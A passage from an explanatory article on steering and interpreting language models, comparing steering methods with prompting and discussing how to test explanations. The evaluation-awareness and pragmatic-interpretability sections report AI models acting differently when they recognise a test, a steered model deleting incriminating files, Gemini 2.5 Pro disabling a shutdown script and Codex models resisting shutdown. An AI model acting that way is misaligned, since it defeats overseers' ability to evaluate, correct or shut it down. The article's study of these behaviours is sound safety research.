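A fluent, relevant response that only hints at the concept scores 3/(1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method can't score well by filling the response with the concept and ignoring the instruction. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength for each concept on five instructions and tested it on the other five.

The table shows averages over the two models and their layers. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights, while LoReFT trains small edits to its activations. ReFT-r1, which the team introduced, trains one direction jointly for detection and steering.

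| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
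| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

SAE latents did worse than the difference in means on both parts, although training an SAE takes a lot of compute and the difference in means needs only a few labelled examples. The advantage in steering varied by concept, and the difference in means had a win rate of 58.7% across concepts, counting ties as half.

Good detection did not imply good steering. Linear probes were among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Choosing SAE latents with labelled examples raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve their steering.

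Some of the SAEs' poor performance comes from wrong descriptions, because a wrongly described latent fails the test even if it steers reliably towards something else. The ratings are also noisy. In a check, five people's ratings correlated at 0.57 with each other and 0.58 with GPT-4o-mini's. Small differences between methods therefore mean little, but the gap between 0.165 and 0.894 is far too large to be explained by noise.

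In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether better descriptions of latents would improve steering, and by how much. They matched latents of Gemma 2 9B with the tags users gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A latent was labelled "baseball" if it was active mainly on posts with that tag. With labels from several of the sites, SAE steering scored close to LoRA's result in AxBench but below prompting. The new concepts were probably easier than the original AxBench concepts used for the LoRA score, since prompting also scored higher with the new labels. Even so, the result shows that AxBench underestimated what well-labelled latents can do. Jørgensen and Hansen still describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for checking labels than for products.

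### Newer methods and their side effects

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS, which trains an intervention on preferences between responses. RePS narrowed the gap between steering and prompting on Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. When used to suppress a concept, it also withstood jailbreaks that defeated an instruction in the prompt, an advantage that average scores on cooperative prompts do not capture.

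Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, took prompting as their model. They ran language models on the same response with and without an instruction to be sycophantic (to flatter the user) and compared the activations. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their method therefore adjusts the strength at each token:

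h_new = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

Training adjusts w, b and v so that the steered activations match those a successful prompt produces. The A-PSR version does this in every layer. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) presents FLAS, which replaces the single push with several small steps whose direction depends on the current activation.

These are the AxBench scores for layer 20, except that A-PSR acts on all layers:

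| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latent | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS, single vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| FLAS | 1.015 | 1.113 |

By May 2026, steering had overtaken prompting on the benchmark's measure. But the measure covers only concept expression, relevance and fluency, and a gain on one can hide a loss on another. On the smaller model, answers steered with A-PSR expressed the concepts more strongly than prompted answers did, but were noticeably less relevant.

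*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) made a broader comparison. It tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and added measures of knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, social bias, truthfulness, refusals and resistance to jailbreaks. Compared with prompting, any activation steering method that made the models express concepts more strongly also did more damage on average across eleven measures. Steering methods that train the intervention generally did better than those that calculate a direction from averages or take it from an SAE.

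The average arbitrarily gives every measure equal weight, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. With more than 99.8% of these sets, no method beat prompting on both concept expression and damage. When they drew weights concentrated on a few measures, the figure fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. Somebody who cares about only one or two abilities may therefore find a steering method that does better than prompting.

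Prompting has an advantage in these tests because developers train chat models to follow instructions. But a prompt has no equivalent of α, which a researcher can keep increasing to get a stronger effect than a prompt gives, as long as the extra damage is acceptable. The AxBench scores in the tables and Yang and colleagues' comparison cover only two small models released in 2024, so they do not show whether the same ranking holds for the most capable models.

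### Variation between inputs and unplanned changes

An average effect can hide many failures. Suppose steering raises the logit difference in favour of the intended answer by 2 on 65% of prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other 35%. The average change is +0.95, which looks like success.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tested vectors built from several types of prompt, using 250 training and 500 evaluation samples for each type and dataset. Vectors from every type raised the average logit difference, but 29–43% of the samples, depending on the type, shifted in the opposite direction. On the six least steerable datasets, about half did.

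Researchers can partly predict this from the training data. For each training pair, they can subtract the activation without the behaviour from the activation with it. The steering vector is the average of these differences, and it describes none of them well if they point in many directions. When they point in similar directions, the vector tends to have a larger effect and to shift fewer samples the wrong way.

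Steering also works better for some behaviours than for others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarizes experiments from 2024 on Llama 2 7B and Qwen 14B, in which the same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models. Part of the variation came from the models' preference for particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B". The vectors also had weaker effects when the prompt included instructions for or against the behaviour, so a vector that works on plain questions may fail under a different system prompt.

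Yang and colleagues also trained each method on English examples and tested it on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows the changes in score, on the scale of 0 to 2, for Gemma 2 2B, with each method at the strength that gave the best overall score.

| Method | Concept gained, English | Concept gained, other languages | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages |
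|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Most methods expressed the concept about as strongly in the other languages, but their responses followed the instruction less closely. A test that measured only the intended effect would have missed this decline. FLAS was an exception and lost more than half of its effect in the other languages.

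Steering along a single direction can also change abilities that its label doesn't cover, sometimes for the better. A weak push towards certain concepts raised the 2B model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A push in the opposite direction removed the gain or lowered the score, so not just any small disturbance would have helped. Yang and colleagues infer that some of the steered concepts overlap with whatever the model uses to answer such questions.

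### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Prompting is a poor substitute for steering when the aim is to change what a model assumes. For example, if a model behaves well in a safety test because it recognizes the test, the result underestimates how often it would misbehave elsewhere. A prompt insisting that the situation is real might only make the model more suspicious. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes an attempt to suppress this recognition by steering the model's internal activations.

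The main test was a set of 100 artificial scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said in over 80% of them that it might be in a test, and it took no misaligned action in any of the 100. Anthropic's researchers had also compared SAE latents in a version of the model from early in post-training with those in the final model. On such scenarios, latents for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text were more active in the final model.

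They then steered against 14 vectors, one at a time, at every token:

- Ten were SAE latents. Four of these came from the comparison between training stages, and the researchers found the rest by less systematic methods, such as looking at which latents were active when the model mentioned being tested.
- Four were differences between the activations on two contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

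Every vector reduced how often the model mentioned being tested, and some also made it misbehave. Most vectors gave a rate of misaligned actions of either 0% or 1–5%, and the highest rate was 8–9%. In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files. When the researchers steered against the vector for "testing" as opposed to "conversation", the model carried out its routine tasks and then deleted the files.

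As a control, the researchers steered against ten random SAE latents with vectors of the same size. These reduced talk of testing by a smaller amount and caused no misaligned actions, which is good evidence that the effect did not come from disturbance alone. The control is a better comparison for the SAE latents than for the four contrast vectors, because the researchers had not scaled the contrast vectors to a common size. They also tuned the strengths by hand and discarded garbled transcripts. The 8% figure is the highest result among 14 vectors on 100 prompts, so it probably overstates that vector's effect on new prompts.

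The effect depended heavily on the scenario:

| Test | Said it was a test, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial scenarios (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the artificial scenarios, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11% of the time without steering. Anthropic concludes that the newer model behaves better partly, but not entirely, because it is aware of being tested. In a separate set of 50 simulated conversations, steering against several of the vectors also increased concerning behaviour. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions rather than pursuing harmful aims of its own.

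Two other explanations remain possible. A vector may combine awareness of testing with something closer to ethical caution, although neither the contrasting prompts nor the texts that activate the latents mention good or bad behaviour. Steering may also have weakened the model's reasoning, since the steered model deleted the files without discussing the decision, while the unsteered model usually discusses such decisions when it misbehaves.

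The issue has persisted in later models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. It also reports that the effects on the model's behaviour have so far been modest.

### Removing a shortcut from a classifier

An intervention can also repair a model. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced a method called SHIFT and tested it on a classifier that predicts from a short biography whether the person is a professor or a nurse. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. The goal was to make the classifier work on a balanced set, with men and women in both professions, without using any balanced data.

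SHIFT has three main steps:

1. Find the SAE latents that affect the classifier's decision.
2. Have a person inspect each latent and judge whether it is relevant to the profession.
3. Ablate the irrelevant ones. The researcher can then also retrain the classifier on what remains.

The researchers judged 55 latents irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. Ablating them almost completely removed the classifier's dependence on gender. This worked as well as ablating the 55 latents with the largest effect on gender predictions, which researchers could identify only with the balanced data.

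This is a stronger test of the descriptions than checking whether each one is plausible, because wrong judgements would have left the bias in place or removed information about the profession. The case was easy in one respect, since anybody who reads biographies of male professors and female nurses can guess the shortcut. An unexpected shortcut would be harder to recognize in a list of latents.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automated the procedure to compare SAEs. Its score is the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves:

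S = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_oracle − A_biased)

A_biased is the original classifier's accuracy on the balanced set, A_ablated is its accuracy after ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. If these are 60%, 84% and 90%, the score is (84 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.8. Chanin's tests on synthetic data are a reason not to treat a high score as proof that an SAE is good.

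*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) applied CircuitLasso, a different way of choosing latents, to the same biographies and compared it with SHIFT. A person still identified the latents related to gender, but CircuitLasso needed fewer latents and much less computing time than SHIFT.

### Control compared with normal use

Successful steering, like a successful swap, does not show that the model normally uses the direction. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs and the logit lens edited activations in nearly perpendicular directions, even when both introduced the same topic. We therefore cannot tell from the success of these edits which direction, if either, the model uses to bring up the topic when it is not being steered.

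Heyman and Vandeputte compared steering with what a prompt does inside the model. They calculated how far the change that a method makes to the activations is from the change that the prompt makes:

error = ‖Δ_prompt − Δ_method‖ / ‖Δ_prompt‖

Unsteered activations have an error of 1. Steering Llama 3.2 3B towards sycophancy by adding a constant vector in one layer raised the error in that layer above 1, so the steered activations were further from the prompted ones than unsteered activations were. Later layers partly corrected this. With A-PSR, the error from layer 10 onwards was lower than that of a differently worded prompt with the same purpose. Of these methods, A-PSR most plausibly imitates something the model already does.

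Three further checks help to establish whether a model normally uses a direction v.

On unedited inputs, the projection vᵀh (how far the activation h extends along v) should differ between cases with and without the behaviour. Measuring this on the prompt alone is best, because the response may already contain the behaviour and cause the difference.

**Necessity.** Removing the projection should weaken the behaviour where it occurs naturally:

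h_ablated = h − (vᵀh)v

Steering in the negative direction is a different intervention from ablation. If the projection is normally 2, ablation sets it to 0, while subtracting 6v sets it to −4, which the model may never produce. If ablation has no effect, the researcher still has to look for backup components.

**Dose.** Let m₁ and m₀ be the average projections on natural inputs with and without the behaviour. The strength needed to change the behaviour can then be expressed as a multiple of the natural difference:

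dose = α / (m₁ − m₀)

At a dose of 1, steering moves a typical input from one group's average to the other's. If the behaviour changes only at a dose of 10, the natural differences along v are probably too small to explain the behaviour. AxBench reports steering strengths on a related scale, as multiples of the largest activation found in its own texts.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran the first check on an earlier version of the model, because the final version rarely responded without mentioning a test. The researchers took ten responses to each of the 100 artificial scenarios. Among the responses that did not mention a test, the activity of the four latents from the training comparison predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance, and less well still when the researchers used the prompts alone. The researchers steered with the vectors instead of ablating them. They scaled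 the SAE vectors to the overall size of the activations and multiplied the contrast vectors by a fixed number, but neither method makes clear how large the steering was compared with the natural variation along each vector in these scenarios. The experiment shows that suppressing these vectors can bring out misaligned behaviour in some scenarios, but the evidence that the vectors normally hold such behaviour back is much weaker.

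## What practical usefulness shows about an explanation

A detector or steering vector can work even if the explanation behind it is wrong. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of 138 studies, illustrates this with a network small enough to check by hand.

### An example with three numbers

The network's internal state is (h₁, h₂, h₃), and its output is h₂ + h₃. On input A the state is (2, 0, 1), so the output is 1. On input B the state is (0, 0, 0), so the output is 0. The output doesn't depend on h₁. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is dormant (0 on both inputs). Normally, only h₃ produces the difference in output between A and B.

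Researchers who want to detect input A can read h₁. h₁ is a better choice than h₃ because it differs by 2 between the inputs instead of 1, so noise is less likely to hide the difference. Researchers who want to control the output can change h₂, because adding 1 to it on input B raises the output from 0 to 1. Both methods work, but neither involves h₃. Ablating one number at a time gives the right explanation, because on input A only setting h₃ to 0 changes the output.

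The tests are less reliable for directions that mix several numbers. Take v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines h₁ and h₂. Swapping the component along v from A into B gives:

h_B + v vᵀ(h_A − h_B) = (1, 1, 0)

The output is now 1, as on input A, although h₃ is still 0. The swap acted through the dormant h₂, as in Makelov and colleagues' network.

Ablating v does not reveal the mistake. Removing the component along v from A gives (2, 0, 1) − (1, 1, 0) = (1, −1, 1), and the output falls to 0. The direction looks necessary only because the ablation pushes h₂ to −1, a value neither input produces.

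| Test | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: value on A and on B | 2 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1.41 and 0 |
| Steering: output on B after adding 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Swap: output on B with the value from A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablation: output on A without it | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On all four tests, v looks much like h₃. A researcher can tell them apart by swapping the two parts of v separately or by holding h₂ at 0 during the swap. The output on B stays at 0 in each case. Lamsiyah and colleagues invented the numbers for illustration and do not claim that all trained SAEs have this problem.

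### The pragmatic position

Some people who use a detector don't need to know about h₃. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) bases a research strategy on such partial understanding. Neel Nanda's team had hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks, but this still seemed far out of reach. SAEs left errors that showed no sign of disappearing, self-repair made ablations hard to interpret, and most techniques worked poorly on long reasoning and tool use. Meanwhile, very incomplete explanations had been enough for useful results, such as steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 against evaluation awareness.

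The team now measures its progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests on current models that stand in for goals concerning future ones. For example, if the goal is to find hidden aims in powerful systems, a proxy task could be to find an aim that other researchers have planted in a current model. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the goal.

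Proxy tasks can also test understanding. Researchers supervised by the team compared a base model with a version trained to reason step by step. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to correct itself. Given the "Wait", the base model could continue fairly well, so the researchers suspected that it could already backtrack but was bad at doing so at the right time. To test this, they generated the text with the base model and used the reasoning model only to determine when to apply a steering vector that triggered backtracking. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. This is good evidence about what the training taught, but it does not identify the components involved.

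Google DeepMind also recommends starting with the simplest methods: prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script after learning that it would be shut down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied. They had explained the behaviour without examining the model's activations. Palisade, a research organization, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation may not hold for other models.

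The team judged SAEs by the same standard. It had spent much of 2024 reducing their reconstruction error, but could not tell how useful a given reduction was. It learned more from practical tests, such as one where SAE probes generalized less well than dense probes to new harmful requests. The team concluded that SAEs are good for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but that researchers who already know what they want to study should build a dataset for it.

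### How the comparison affects the result

Practical results also depend on experimental choices. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark for steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer in a chosen language. Steering with a difference in means scored 84.5 when the difference was calculated directly from activations and 42.3 when it was calculated from SAE latents. But the best settings for the two methods used different layers, and SAEs were available for only some layers, so the scores show which procedure worked better but not whether the latents were the reason.

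The benefit of amplifying a circuit can depend heavily on the prompt. Amplifying a circuit for judging film reviews in Gemma-2-2B raised the F1 score from 45.3 to 82.5 with one prompt, but only from 86.4 to 89.4 with another. A researcher who tried only the first prompt would greatly overestimate how much amplification helps a well-prompted model.

Methods may also receive different information. One SAE method corrects wrong answers caused by irrelevant documents, but it adjusts the latents towards the known correct answer. Its success rate is therefore not comparable with that of a method that has to detect and correct the mistake without being given the answer.

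Finally, the SAE's own error can distort the result. If an experimenter replaces an activation h with the SAE's edited reconstruction, the model loses everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the intended change:

h_new = h + D(z_new − z)

Here z is the set of latents, and D decodes them into an activation. Suppose h is 5 along some direction, the SAE reconstructs it as 4, and the edit should remove 2. The formula gives 3. Inserting the edited reconstruction instead gives 2, which makes the edit look stronger than it is.

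### Problems that ordinary training cannot solve

Prompting and fine-tuning are hard to beat on many tasks. Samuel Marks, whose team ran the hidden-objective game, argued in 2025 that interpretability should be tested where these methods face an obstacle inherent to the task. If developers can make a bad behaviour appear and can recognize it, they can usually train it away. Using interpretability to steer a model with examples of the desired behaviour is therefore unpromising.

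One obstacle is a lack of suitable data. Suppose a classifier is trained to detect pneumonia from X-rays, but all the pneumonia cases come from one hospital and all the others from a second. It may learn to recognize the hospital instead. Collecting balanced data could mean moving sick patients, but an interpretability tool might find and remove the shortcut without such data, as SHIFT did for a classifier that relied on gender in biographies. The problem is harder when two models behave identically on every available test, but one would misbehave given an opportunity that the tests don't provide. More training on the same tests cannot distinguish them, but their internal computations may differ.

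The other obstacle is that people may be unable to judge a model's output because they lack information that the model has. For example, the model may contain the information that its code cheats on a test in a way too subtle for reviewers to notice. A tool that extracts such hidden information can also report information that the model doesn't have, so researchers first need to test it on models whose hidden information they already know.

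Marks advises developers to try collecting better data before they turn to interpretability. Removing a shortcut without such data is also more informative, because it is evidence that the descriptions of the latents are accurate, as it was with SHIFT.

### Actionability as a criterion

Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), propose a broader standard, under which research is actionable if its findings guide actions towards goals outside interpretability, including safety and better performance. An action counts only if people would not have taken it without the findings, so a fair test compares people who have the findings with people who don't.

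They rate research by how precisely it specifies an action and how well it has tested the action's value. They rate early work on circuits low on both, although they consider such exploration essential, and rate Anthropic's use of activations in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 high on both. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, reviewers flagged 21.8% of submissions as not actionable enough.

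Orgad and colleagues want researchers to compare interpretability methods with prompting and fine-tuning, not only with each other. When an explanation is meant to help a doctor or another user, they recommend measuring whether the person makes better or faster decisions with it. A faithful explanation can fail this test because the user doesn't understand it. Orgad and colleagues also keep mechanistic faithfulness as a separate criterion, which requires interventions to have the predicted effects. The separate criterion matters because an explanation can be actionable without being faithful, like the direction v in the three-number network.

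### Objections and replies

Performance on a proxy task can stop reflecting progress toward the goal it represents. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. The hidden-objective game had a related weakness, because auditors received a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, and some solutions amounted to a clever text search. Google DeepMind's remedy is to keep looking for ways a proxy could fail, test on different data, and replace a proxy that no longer tracks the goal. It is unclear how reliably researchers would notice that a proxy no longer tracks the goal, since the goal concerns models that don't exist yet.

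Another worry is that simple tools will perform best in these comparisons without revealing how the model works, and that methods that do reveal mechanisms will lose support. Google DeepMind replies that a new method has to outperform simpler ones, but a new insight only has to lead to a correct, nontrivial prediction.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published four days later, argues that full understanding is still worth pursuing. Its OpenAI author compares a fix that nobody understands to changing software settings until a fault disappears, because either may stop working without warning. The essay proposes tests that don't depend on an application, such as replacing a model's activations with ones simulated from an explanation and checking whether the model still performs well. All existing methods score zero on the strictest tests, which leaves plenty of room to measure progress.

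One commenter replied that no person can hold all the details of a large model in mind, and that being certain of the answer to even one question would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that could invalidate it. The commenter supports most of the research but thinks it would hardly differ from the pragmatic approach if its goal were less ambitious.

Another commenter warned that using an interpretability tool creates pressure for a model to hide what the tool detects. In the three-number network, for example, training that penalizes h₁ would stop the detector from working without changing the output, because the output depends on h₃. A detector based on h₃ would be harder to evade in this way, so understanding the mechanism has practical value.

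The remaining objection is that basic science often pays off late and in ways nobody can foresee. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) gives the example of Galileo. Venetian glassmakers were selling spectacles by 1600, and in 1609 Galileo ground lenses from the same glass, built a telescope, and showed the Venetian Senate distant ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye. He then turned it to the sky, with no practical reason to do so, and discovered the moons of Jupiter. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, similarly doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world.

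The Google DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that part of the field should pursue it. Orgad and colleagues likewise do not require every project to be useful immediately. But the Google DeepMind team expects too many researchers to choose undirected research because they enjoy it, and suggests checking after about two weeks whether a project is making progress. Rohin Shah, also at Google DeepMind, replied to Ngo that most progress in the world is incremental.

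This dispute is mainly about which research to fund, which is a separate question from whether an explanation is true. For example, people could check what Galileo's telescope showed of a ship by waiting for the ship to arrive. This was evidence that the telescope worked, but not that Jupiter had moons. Galileo had to observe Jupiter to show that.

### Matching claims to tests

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for several kinds of claim about SAE latents from weak to strong. The table below extends this grading to mechanistic explanations in general and adds a result that would count against each claim.

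| Claim | Tests | Baseline | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description says when a component is active | Predict its activity on new texts, including near misses | Shuffled descriptions, and the best rule that ignores the description | The baseline predicts equally well |
| The activations contain information about harmful content, beyond the wording | Test a probe on sources left out of training | A text-only classifier | The text-only classifier does as well |
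| A direction controls a behaviour | Steer at several strengths on new prompts and measure side effects | Random directions of the same size | Random directions have the same effect |
| The model uses a part on these inputs | Ablate it, alone and with possible backups, while later neurons stay in their natural ranges | Other parts of similar size | The effect vanishes within the natural ranges, or never appears even without the backups |
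| A circuit carries out a stated algorithm | Swap states where the algorithm predicts a new answer | A network with random weights, and a rival algorithm | The answers do not follow the prediction, or the rival predicts them better |
| Part of a prompt caused a behaviour | Edit that part and sample many responses | The original prompt, and an irrelevant edit of similar size | The behaviour stays as frequent as before |
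| A tool helps people to understand models | Compare auditors with and without it | The best black-box methods with the same budget | There is no uplift |

Researchers need to set the thresholds for these results in advance and have inputs for which competing explanations lead to different predictions. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* gives the example of a neuron that makes a translation model choose the masculine "el doctor". If every doctor in the data is a man, and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor", that would reveal a bias about professions. If the neuron is also active when the sentence states that the doctor is a man, it may represent "male" instead, and the claim of bias needs further evidence.

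If a simpler tool, such as a prompt, changes a behaviour more effectively than a steering vector does, the vector is not the better tool, but it may still control the behaviour. If steering along a direction has side effects, this weakens the claim that the direction is specific to one behaviour, but not the claim that it affects that behaviour. In the three-number network, v passes the tests for detection and control but fails the test for use, because its effect disappears when h₂ stays at 0.
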